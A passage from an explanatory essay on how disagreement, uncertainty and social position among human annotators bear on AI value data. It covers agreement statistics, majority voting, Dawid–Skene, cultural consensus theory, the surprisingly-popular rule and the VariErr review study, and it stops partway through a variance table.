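# Disagreement, uncertainty and social position as evidence in AI value data

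## How human judgments become data about values

Developers teach AI systems what people find fair, harmful or helpful by collecting people's judgments and training the systems on them. These people often disagree, and some are unsure of their own answers. The standard practice is to treat these differences as error and average them away. In a growing body of research, mostly in computing but drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, researchers argue that the differences contain information about values and that averaging destroys it. The dispute matters most when people are divided, because the method of combining their judgments then determines what the system learns.

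### From one judgment to a trained model

Suppose a research team wants a model to recognise unfair treatment. It recruits five annotators, people it pays or asks to provide judgments as data. One item they judge is a short text about a restaurant manager who gives the best-paid shifts to staff without children. Each annotator's recorded judgment of an item is called a label. Three annotators label this text "unfair" and two label it "fair". Labels that express what people find good, fair, harmful or preferable make up value data. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar task, paying 30 workers on the online platform Prolific £9 an hour to rate the fairness of short texts on a graded scale.

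The team now has five labels, but the usual design keeps only one per text. Combining several labels into one is called aggregation, and Arzberger and colleagues list majority vote, averaging and an expert's ruling as the common ways to do it. A majority vote labels the restaurant text "unfair". That label becomes the text's ground truth, which the team uses to score both annotators and models. The team trains the model on thousands of such texts until its outputs match the labels, then tests it on texts it has not seen. In training, a text that split the annotators three to two gets the same kind of label as a text on which all five agreed. If the restaurant text is in the test, a model that answers "fair" counts as wrong, although two of the five annotators gave that answer.

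Developers train chatbots with a variant of this procedure. Annotators see two AI answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The two answers and the choice form a preference pair. The developer uses many of these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers. This training usually uses a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model but still use preference pairs.

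This method uses preferences as a proxy for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. A preference reveals little about the value behind it, because an annotator may pick an answer for being accurate, short or kind, and the resulting pair looks the same in each case.

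Annotators often disagree in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets by Zhang and colleagues. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. By that count, more than a fifth of all the examples contained disagreement that error alone does not explain. Yet Xu and colleagues point out that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per example or publish a single consensus label.

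### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check how often their annotators agree before trusting the labels. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. If 95% of items belong to one category, two annotators who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement is worse than chance. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, complained that language researchers were reporting agreement in ways that were hard to interpret, and urged them to use the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance.

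Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement depends on each person's habits. A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so if they chose independently they would both say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and both say "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

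κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The variant that Carletta recommended estimates chance agreement by pooling how often the two annotators use each category, and it gives 0.34 on the same table. The calculation would be the same if the categories were "fair" and "unfair".

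Language researchers took their thresholds for reliability from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in social science. A kappa above 0.8 counted as good reliability, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Many medical researchers use a looser scale. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art".

A low kappa counted against the data because researchers treated annotators as measuring instruments. If different people produce consistent labels, they have probably understood the guidelines in the same way. If their labels are inconsistent, Artstein and Poesio reason, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. Those two explanations account for most disagreement about the function of an utterance in a dialogue, but people judging fairness may also disagree because they hold different views, even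 when they all understand the categories.

High agreement does not prove the labels right either. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice. Fear of losing pay can also produce agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites reports that workers with this fear suppress their own view and guess what the client wants.

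Many real datasets would fall below the old thresholds. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports kappas of 0.54 for Amharic, 0.53 for Moroccan Arabic and 0.61 for Hausa on texts that three annotators each marked as positive, negative or neutral. All three annotators agreed on only 52% to 64% of the texts. Specialists grading ovarian cancer slides have reached a kappa of just 0.25, so low agreement is not limited to matters of opinion. Kappa is still in standard use. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among agreement measures, advises researchers to also report confidence intervals and analyse the patterns of disagreement.

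### Two readings of a split vote

The three-to-two vote on the restaurant text could reflect error or real disagreement, and the five labels alone are not enough to tell which. If the text is either fair or unfair and some annotators misjudged it, more annotators would help, and a majority vote is a sensible way to cancel the mistakes. If all five understood the text and the question, the vote records how people like them divide, and more annotators would measure that division more precisely without removing it. The vote could also reflect both, if one of the two dissenters clicked the wrong button and the other meant their answer.

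Kappa does not distinguish between the readings, because it counts disagreements without regard to their pattern. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which a model could learn well from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random. The model could also learn poorly from labels with high agreement if the few disagreements followed a pattern, because it learned that pattern too.

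The word "bias" has made the confusion worse. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out that it can mean distance from the true value, in the statistical sense, or prejudice against a person or group, in the social sense. If a team treats the average label as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator from the community that a text describes may know more about it than the others do, and the average label may reflect the others' prejudice. A team therefore cannot conclude that an annotator is bad just because they are an outlier, although this example does not show that outliers are usually better informed.

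### Three separate claims

Arzberger and colleagues propose treating subjectivity, uncertainty and social positioning as "epistemic resources". Much of the literature defends all three ideas together, but they are separate claims and each needs its own evidence.

Subjectivity is informative if a label reveals something lasting about how the annotator judges. Evidence for this would be that annotators differ from each other consistently, so that knowing who gave a label helps to predict it. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Geva and colleagues in which models fitted to particular annotators performed better even at question answering, a task that few would call subjective.

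Uncertainty concerns how sure a person is. The five annotators might split three to two even though each is certain, or all choose "unfair" even though each hesitates. Researchers can therefore learn little about uncertainty from ordinary labels, and to study it they have to collect something more, such as a confidence rating or a second choice.

Social position is a person's place in society, including gender, class, ethnicity, work and experience, as it affects what they notice and how they judge. Five people of the same background can split three to two, so disagreement alone does not establish that social position matters. Researchers also need to know who gave each label and to find that the labels differ between social groups. Munir and colleagues describe a case from Chicago, where community members marked more local Twitter posts as aggressive than student annotators did. They write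 that the students "underestimated" aggression, which treats the community's labels as the standard. The claim that one group saw more accurately needs an argument beyond the observed difference.

### How the view changed

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early case against assuming that every example has a single correct label. They asked online crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. Workers disagreed about this sentence, from which a reader may infer that antibiotics treat typhus although it doesn't say so. They all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", since it reflected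 how clearly a sentence expressed the relation.

Aroyo and Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation, including that every item has one correct interpretation and that detailed guidelines improve the data. To dispute the claim about guidelines, they cited a 2002 project whose rules treated geographic relations as static. Under those rules, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. Such rules raise agreement scores but force annotators to make choices they may not believe are correct. Aroyo and Welty instead gave each sentence to about 15 workers, added up their choices, and used the totals to score how clearly the sentence expressed each relation.

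Their wider claim, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", goes well beyond this evidence. The typhus sentence is an example of item ambiguity, which means the item is hard for anyone to judge, so even people with identical values could disagree about it. The researchers also kept a filter for careless workers, which removed anyone who regularly differed from the crowd and seldom agreed with any other individual worker. This filter could remove a sincere annotator with a rare opinion.

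Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term now used for plausible variation between labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right. On this account, a single label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often does not for "Is this comment toxic?". Plank lists telling variation from error in practice as an open problem. Xu and colleagues later went further and called for preserving variation as an end in itself.

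*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021; final version 2023, with Cabitza as first author) calls the wider position perspectivism and distinguishes two forms. Weak perspectivism gathers several judgments of each item but still produces one label. This includes cases where experts discuss an item and agree on one answer. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and testing. For the restaurant text, the simplest strong method puts five copies into the training data, three marked "unfair" and two marked "fair". A model that fits those copies well will give "unfair" a probability of about 0.6. A label that gives probabilities for the possible answers, such as 0.6 for "unfair" and 0.4 for "fair", is called a soft label.

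These definitions concern what researchers do with labels. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) adds a theory of truth to each. Weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists, while strong perspectivism assumes that several valid answers coexist and that correctness depends on the group. Researchers can follow either practice without accepting the theory attached to it. For instance, a team can keep all five labels while believing that two are mistaken, because it does not yet know which two.

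### Where the view stands in 2026

Researchers who study annotation now widely accept that disagreement can be informative. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works and describe a steady change in what the models predict. Early methods assumed one hidden true label per item and estimated how reliable each annotator was. Later methods predict each annotator's labels separately, or represent annotators as points in a shared mathematical space so that a model can handle thousands of people who each labelled only a few items. The newest methods are designed to predict the whole distribution of answers. Data have also become easier to find. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) brings together 46 English datasets that keep several people's labels for each item.

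Everyday practice has moved much less. In the annotation work that *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) tabulates, majority vote fell from 14.1% of cases in 2018 to 2021 to 12.0% in 2022 to 2025, while soft labels rose from 0.4% to 0.6%. The share that reported how many annotators judged each item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%, so readers of over a third of the recent work cannot tell how many judgments produced each label. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) finds that single labels remain the norm in evaluation. According to Fleisig and colleagues, one reason is that a model usually has to give one output, and researchers have few ways to grade it except against a majority label.

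The older view also appears in teaching. Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, had students label how much hair was visible in images of skin lesions and surveyed 43 of the students. Most recognised that personal interpretation affects the labels, but many asked for clearer guidelines to reduce disagreement.

Smart and colleagues observe that developers are replacing some human annotators with AI models that evaluate other models' answers. The remaining annotators often check labels that a machine has proposed, and Munir and colleagues cite evidence that checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. Agreement reached this way reflects the suggestion as well as the checkers' own judgment.

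Xu and Jurgens identify problems that remain unsolved. Most studies take the disagreement in a dataset as given, and models rarely represent its causes, which include the wording of the task, the answer scale and the annotators' fatigue. Fairness studies in this field mostly report gaps between groups of annotators without stating what outcome would be fair.

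## When averaging labels is the right method

Averaging is the right way to combine labels when annotators are all trying to report the same fact and their mistakes are unrelated. A clear case is counting how many times the name "Susan" appears in a document, an example from Kraus and Kroll's *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025). If two people report different totals, at least one of them has miscounted, and correcting the mistake discards nobody's point of view. The statistical methods for tasks like this are old, often work very well, and depend on assumptions that researchers can state exactly.

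### Errors that cancel

The starting point is a model that psychologists and survey researchers have long used:

observed label = true value + error

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates measurement error with a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. In annotation, the true value belongs to the item rather than to the person answering, as it does in a survey, and each annotator's label is an attempt to measure it.

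Suppose annotators rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 100. The true value is 60, and each rating typically misses it by 20 points (the standard deviation), with no tendency to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, high ratings offset low ones, and the typical error of an average of n ratings is 20/√n. It falls to 10 points with four annotators and to 4 points with 25.

Averaging does not cancel errors that annotators share. Chew and colleagues divide annotation error into three parts, which come from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Averaging over many people reduces the last two, because strict annotators offset lenient ones and tired annotators err in different directions. It does not reduce the error that comes from the item, which is the same for everyone. If a sarcastic comment reads as praise to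 most people, their average rating will be too low however many of them rate it. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of just 0.2, the average of 25 ratings has a typical error of almost 10 points, compared with 4 if the errors were independent, and no number of annotators will bring it below about 9.

The model also gives each item a single true value. Chew and colleagues extend it to allow a different true value for each annotator, as described in the next section.

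### Majority votes

Condorcet worked out the equivalent result for yes-or-no labels in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and each voter is right or wrong independently of the others, then the probability of a correct majority rises toward 1 as the group grows.

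Take five annotators who are each right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The total is about 0.84, so five mediocre annotators together do much better than any one of them. Eleven such annotators reach 0.92, and 25 reach 0.98. By the same theorem, if each annotator is right with probability 0.3, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further.

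The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret vote does not guarantee independent judgments, because people who never communicate may still rely on the same evidence, speak the same language or work in the same noisy room. A shared influence that misleads one of them is then likely to mislead the others. A theorist can restore independence by considering only cases in which these influences are the same, but in some of those cases the influences will lead most people to the wrong answer.

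A later version of the theorem therefore assumes only that voters face favourable circumstances more often than equally unfavourable ones. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more reliable but never infallible. A large enough crowd of annotators can be right about most of a dataset but still be almost certain to mislabel one type of text in it.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

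A majority vote counts every annotator equally, although some are more careful than others. A researcher who had the correct answers could score the annotators and give the better ones more weight, but that researcher would hardly need annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this. Their application was medical: several doctors had taken histories from the same patients, and nobody knew the true answers. Their algorithm estimates the answers and the error rates together, using each to improve the other. Applied to labels of "fair" and "unfair", it runs as follows:

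1. Estimate each item's true label, for instance from the share of annotators who chose it.
2. Treat these estimates as correct and work out each annotator's error rates. How often did this person answer "fair" on the items that seem to be unfair, and "unfair" on the items that seem to be fair? Also work out how common each label is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each item's true label, so that reliable annotators count for more.
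4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. The probability that an item is unfair is proportional to the share of unfair items, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if the item were unfair. The same calculation for "fair" gives a second number, and the two are scaled to add up to 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through an example with two categories, here renamed "unfair" and "fair". One item in five is unfair, and the three annotators have these habits:

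| Annotator | Says "unfair" when the item is unfair | Says "unfair" when the item is fair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 |

A and B label an item "unfair" and C labels it "fair". The number for "unfair" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the number for "fair" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Scaled to sum to 1, these numbers give a probability of 0.11 that the item is unfair. The majority label is probably wrong because unfair items are rare, A and B raise many false alarms, and C misses few unfair items.

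That 0.11 measures doubt about a single answer, not the share of people who find the item unfair. Munir and colleagues list a "soft" version of Dawid–Skene among the methods that preserve plural values. In the standard model, however, more labels usually push the probability towards 0 or 1, even if the annotators stay just as divided.

When an item does have one answer, the method can make data usable despite low agreement scores. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per item from online workers, who chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. The model assigned most items a sense with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had shown low agreement, and the data cost less than half as much as with the conventional approach. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a test with simulated annotators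 in which Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The gain rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators were more likely to miss a positive item than to label a negative one positive. The simulation gave every item a true label and every annotator an independent vote, so it measures the benefit when those two assumptions hold.

Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true answer, that annotators make errors independently given that answer, and that annotators are, on the whole, better than chance. The last assumption is necessary because labels from accurate annotators look the same as labels from annotators who reverse every answer. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model can use the labels of one annotator who is always wrong by treating each one as its opposite, but it fails if too many annotators are like this.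 Researchers often build this assumption in. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the algorithm to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, set its starting values to favour accurate annotators and anchored them with 400 human labels.

### When most annotators miss the same thing

Suppose five annotators check texts for insults, and one text contains a coded insult, a phrase that seems harmless to anyone who does not know the code. Four annotators do not know it, and each spots the insult with probability 0.2. The fifth does, and spots it with probability 0.9. A majority can flag the text in two ways:

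- The informed annotator spots the insult and at least two of the others do too: 0.9 × 0.181 ≈ 0.163.
- The informed annotator misses it and at least three of the others spot it: 0.1 × 0.027 ≈ 0.003.

The majority is right about 17% of the time, while the informed annotator alone would be right 90% of the time. A larger group in the same proportions, with 20 uninformed annotators and five informed ones, does worse, and its majority is right only about 2% of the time. Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting silences minority perspectives, and here it does so even though no annotator is prejudiced or careless.

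Dawid–Skene was designed to find the better annotators, but whether it helps here depends on the other texts in the batch. Suppose a batch has 1,000 texts, of which 600 are harmless, 300 contain open insults and 100 contain coded ones. Each of the five annotators has a 90% chance of spotting an open insult and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text. They differ only in how likely they are to spot a coded insult.

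The algorithm starts from the majority vote, which marks about 83 of the 100 coded insults as harmless. The informed annotator flagged about 74 of those 83, and step 2 counts all of these flags as false alarms. It therefore estimates this annotator's false-alarm rate at 15%, three times the true rate, and each of the others' at about 6%. As a result, step 3 gives less weight to the informed annotator's flags. The informed annotator is the only one who flagged about 61 of the texts, and about 37 of those contain a coded insult. The algorithm puts the probability that each of the 61 contains one well below 1%. Repeating the steps does not help, because each round starts from labels that already contain the mistake.

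This happens because the algorithm gives each annotator one set of error rates for all insults. Most of the insults are open ones that everyone spots easily, so the algorithm rates the four uninformed annotators as reliable and treats their failure to flag a coded insult as good evidence that the text is harmless. If the batch contained only coded insults and harmless texts, the algorithm could in principle identify who was informed, because the others' occasional correct flags would tend to fall on texts that an informed annotator had also flagged.

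Torrance (1994) described a similar distortion in methods for evaluating medical tests without a known correct answer. When some observers make the same mistakes, these methods usually underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate the error rates of observers who judge independently. A team could try to avoid this by treating one expert annotator's labels as correct, but Walter and Irwig warn against doing this in medicine, where researchers may be tempted to assume that a senior clinician is always right. If they do, the clinician's mistakes will appear as errors by everyone else.

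### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists have the same problem when they interview people about a culture. They do not know in advance the right answers or which informants are knowledgeable. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed what became known as cultural consensus theory. Much as Dawid–Skene does, it assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that informants answer independently, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question. Unlike a majority vote, it includes a test of whether the answers fit these assumptions.

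Competence here is the probability that an informant knows an answer instead of guessing. On true-or-false questions, two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ will give the same answer with probability

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

so the product of their competences is 2M − 1. Suppose A and B give the same answer to 86% of the questions, A and C to 72.5%, and B and C to 70%. The three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, and the only competences that fit are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. The researcher has graded all three without an answer key, and can now weight their answers to work one out. Two informants would not be enough, since they provide one product and two unknowns.

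With more informants there are many more pairs than unknowns, which makes it possible to test whether everyone shares one answer key. If they do, a single factor, competence, should explain the whole pattern of agreement between pairs. Romney and colleagues look for a first factor that is positive for every informant and several times as large as the second.

Romney and colleagues first tried the method on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions, and the competence scores they calculated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. With only four of the students, two of them weak, it still recovered 37. The one it missed with the full group was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most students wrongly believed. Romney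 and colleagues accept that no such method can fully guard against an error the majority shares.

They then applied it to interviews in a Guatemalan town, where informants had classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing a hot or a cold remedy. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, which is strong evidence of a shared answer key. For remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first factor. The researchers checked whether the informants formed two groups with different beliefs, but the 12 with positive scores did not share an answer key either. They concluded that the informants had no coherent common view about remedies, although a majority vote would still have produced an answer for every disease.

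A team with value data could use this test before deciding to aggregate. Romney and colleagues did not design the model for personal preferences, and said those would need other models. Later versions can handle some of these cases. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version that allows several answer keys within the same group. The test is weaker when only one person differs from the rest, as in the coded-insult example, because a second factor appears only if several people differ from the main group in the same way.

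A good result can also be misread. In the Guatemalan study, the answer key records what people there believe about contagion, which may differ from what a doctor would say. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to answers from ten language models and from people in ten countries in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. On some topics, a few models had higher competence scores than the human respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that these scores show the models' answers were closer to the majority pattern, not that the models understood the culture better.

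### Using people's predictions of each other

The *Spartacus* question shows the limit of any method that relies only on agreement. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) partly overcome this limit by asking each respondent both to answer the question and to predict how other people will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

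Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who answer yes expect almost everyone to agree, while those who answer no expect to be outnumbered, because they can see why others would make the mistake. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so the rule picks "no".

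To see why the rule works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but are unsure which situation they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, only 60% do. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it. Majority voting would choose "yes" in both situations. Asking people how confident they are does not reliably help either, because both sides were about equally confident on this question.

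Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall. The reduction was 48% on the capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions gave the rule little information. The artworks are most like the coded insult. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised this only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for each person. In effect, the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

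The same reasoning could identify the coded insult. In a large crowd with four uninformed people for every informed one, about 34% would flag the insult, compared with 5% for a harmless text. If people know roughly how often each kind of text attracts flags, their predictions will fall between those figures, so the 34% will be higher than predicted. Five annotators are too few, since a single vote moves the result by 20 percentage points. The rule also works only if somebody in the group has the relevant knowledge, and every annotator has to answer a second question about each item.

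Like the other methods, this rule assumes that there is a correct answer. Suppose 40% of a large group call the restaurant manager's shift policy fair, but the group had predicted that only 25% would. The rule would select "fair" because that answer was more popular than predicted. But if people disagree because their values differ, not their knowledge, the result shows only that they underestimated how many others hold that view.

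## Telling mistakes from real differences in judgment

A split vote on the restaurant manager's shift policy is evidence about values only if the annotators meant their answers. Plank's account of human label variation assumes that people usually give their best judgment, but researchers can't check this with only one label from each person. Some have therefore begun asking annotators to explain their labels and review them later. Others repeat the question or change the instructions to see how much of the disagreement goes away.

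### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

Much of this research uses natural language inference, a task with little moral content. Annotators read one sentence, the premise, and assume it is true. They then decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

In an early test, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) gave nearly 500 of these items to 50 crowd workers each, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) recount in *VariErr NLI*. If the original disagreements had been random mistakes, most workers should have agreed on each item, with a few scattered dissenters. Instead, they found disagreement that they could not dismiss as noise. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), this happened in five popular datasets that had all reported high agreement. A later project, ChaosNLI,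 collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and the new annotators were also divided on most of them.

Occasional slips alone cannot explain a split that persists among 100 people. The split could still come from a mistake that many people share, like the wrong answer about *Spartacus*, or from a difference that a short conversation would clear up. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* describes an experiment in which workers disagreed because some of them found it hard to imagine a less obvious situation in which a sentence would be true. The paper suggests that the workers would have agreed if they could have told each other what they had imagined.

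### Four causes of the same split

The basic error model gives every item one true value. Chew and colleagues extend it by giving each annotator a personal truth about each item, meaning the label that this person believes is correct:

personal truth = shared reading of the item + this annotator's deviation from it

An annotator's label can still differ from their personal truth because of any of the three sources of error in the basic model: item ambiguity, a stable tendency and a passing fluctuation. Chew and colleagues illustrate these terms with four remarks. Two annotators judge twice whether each remark is offensive, and later say whether they stand by their answers.

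| Remark | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | On review | Cause of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | offensive, offensive | not, not | Both stand by their answers | Different personal truths |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | offensive, not | not, offensive | Neither stands by any answer | Item ambiguity |
| "Whatever you say, boss." | offensive, offensive | not, not | Only annotator 1 stands by the answers | Stable tendency |
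| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | not, not | offensive, not | Annotator 2 rejects the first answer | Passing fluctuation |

The annotators have different thresholds for calling the first remark offensive. The second could be sincere or sarcastic, and neither annotator can settle on an answer without context. Both consider the sarcasm in the third remark offensive, but annotator 2 tends to miss subtle cues. Neither considers the fourth offensive, but annotator 2 had a lapse the first time.

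If each annotator had judged the remarks only once, all four remarks would have produced the same one-to-one split. Asking again identifies the ambiguous remark and the lapse, because some answers change. It does not distinguish the first remark from the third, because annotators repeat a habitual oversight as consistently as a considered opinion. To separate those two, the annotators have to review their answers and say whether they still accept them. Even then, someone who misses sarcasm may miss it again and stand by the answer.

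### Asking annotators to check their own labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the VariErr dataset to carry out this kind of review. They gave 500 inference items from ChaosNLI to four annotators, who were master's students and the paper's first author. The annotators could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, for a total of 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

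In one item, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators gave all three possible labels. Two chose neutral because the premise gives only a lowest price, and everyone accepted this reasoning on review. One chose entailment with an explanation that all four, including its author, later rejected. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents and not dollars. This annotator also withdrew the label, although two of the others thought the explanation made sense.

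The annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that counted as an error. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows several annotators and several labels per item. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the team removed the explanations that annotators had rejected when reviewing their own work. It reached 0.69 when the team kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, because this step removes labels that the others disagree with. The average item still had 1.50 different labels after the annotators had checked their own work, down from 1.76 before the review.

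VariErr therefore contains both mistakes and disagreement that remained after review, but its definition of a mistake is open to question. The annotators reviewed their labels after reading everyone else's reasons, so someone who withdrew a label might have noticed a mistake, found another argument more convincing, or gone along with the majority. The annotator who withdrew "contradiction", for example, may have given a reasonable answer and then changed their mind. This would be a bigger problem with questions of fairness, where people can change their minds without having misread anything.

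The explanations also help show where disagreements begin. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted explanations by type of reasoning and found that two annotators who reasoned the same way were very likely to choose the same label. In a similar dataset with explanations, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that 83% of responses contained a single label even though annotators could choose several. Most of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individual indecision.

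Some research on values omits this check. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, study which values people see behind an argument. One argument is that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One reader might connect this with equal opportunity and another with achievement and security. The researchers count an argument as subjective if even one annotator in a group chooses different values from the others, so a careless click has the same effect as a different reading.

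### One shared truth or many personal ones

Chew and colleagues analysed the VariErr data in three ways to test whether disagreements in it look like errors about one shared truth or differences between personal truths.

They first assumed that each item had one correct label, the one whose explanations received the most approval, and counted every other label as an error. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on clear ones. For a typical annotator, the estimates imply an error rate of roughly 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. Measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and the number of words the two sentences shared, explained almost nothing.

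The ninefold figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and such items will have more labels that differ from the most approved one. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this measure comes from the annotations themselves and say it does not show that ambiguity causes errors. Their evidence for passing fluctuations has a similar problem. It comes from comparing two "trials", but these are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes the explanation into account, so they do not show anyone answering differently at different times.

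The second analysis judged each explanation by whether the annotator who wrote it later rejected it. Some annotators rejected their own explanations far more often than others did, but the rejection rate hardly varied between items. The odds of rejection were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues take this to mean that people found their own readings coherent even where others disagreed. Here too, the definition of ambiguity contributes to the result, because an item is more likely to count as ambiguous when someone stands by a minority label. The differences between annotators could also mean that some were more careless, or stricter with themselves, than others.

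The third analysis is Chew and colleagues' proposed diagnostic for deciding between the two accounts. It uses every annotator's judgment of every label to estimate how much the chance of approval depends on the item, the annotator who gave the label, the annotator judging it, and the pairing of the two. If there is one shared truth, the item should matter far more than the other factors, because everyone will struggle with the same items. If there are many personal truths, the annotator who gave the label and the pairing should matter far more than the item, because people who think alike will keep approving each other's labels.

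| Source of variation in approval | Variance |
|---|---|
| Person judging the label | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of the two people | 0.23 |
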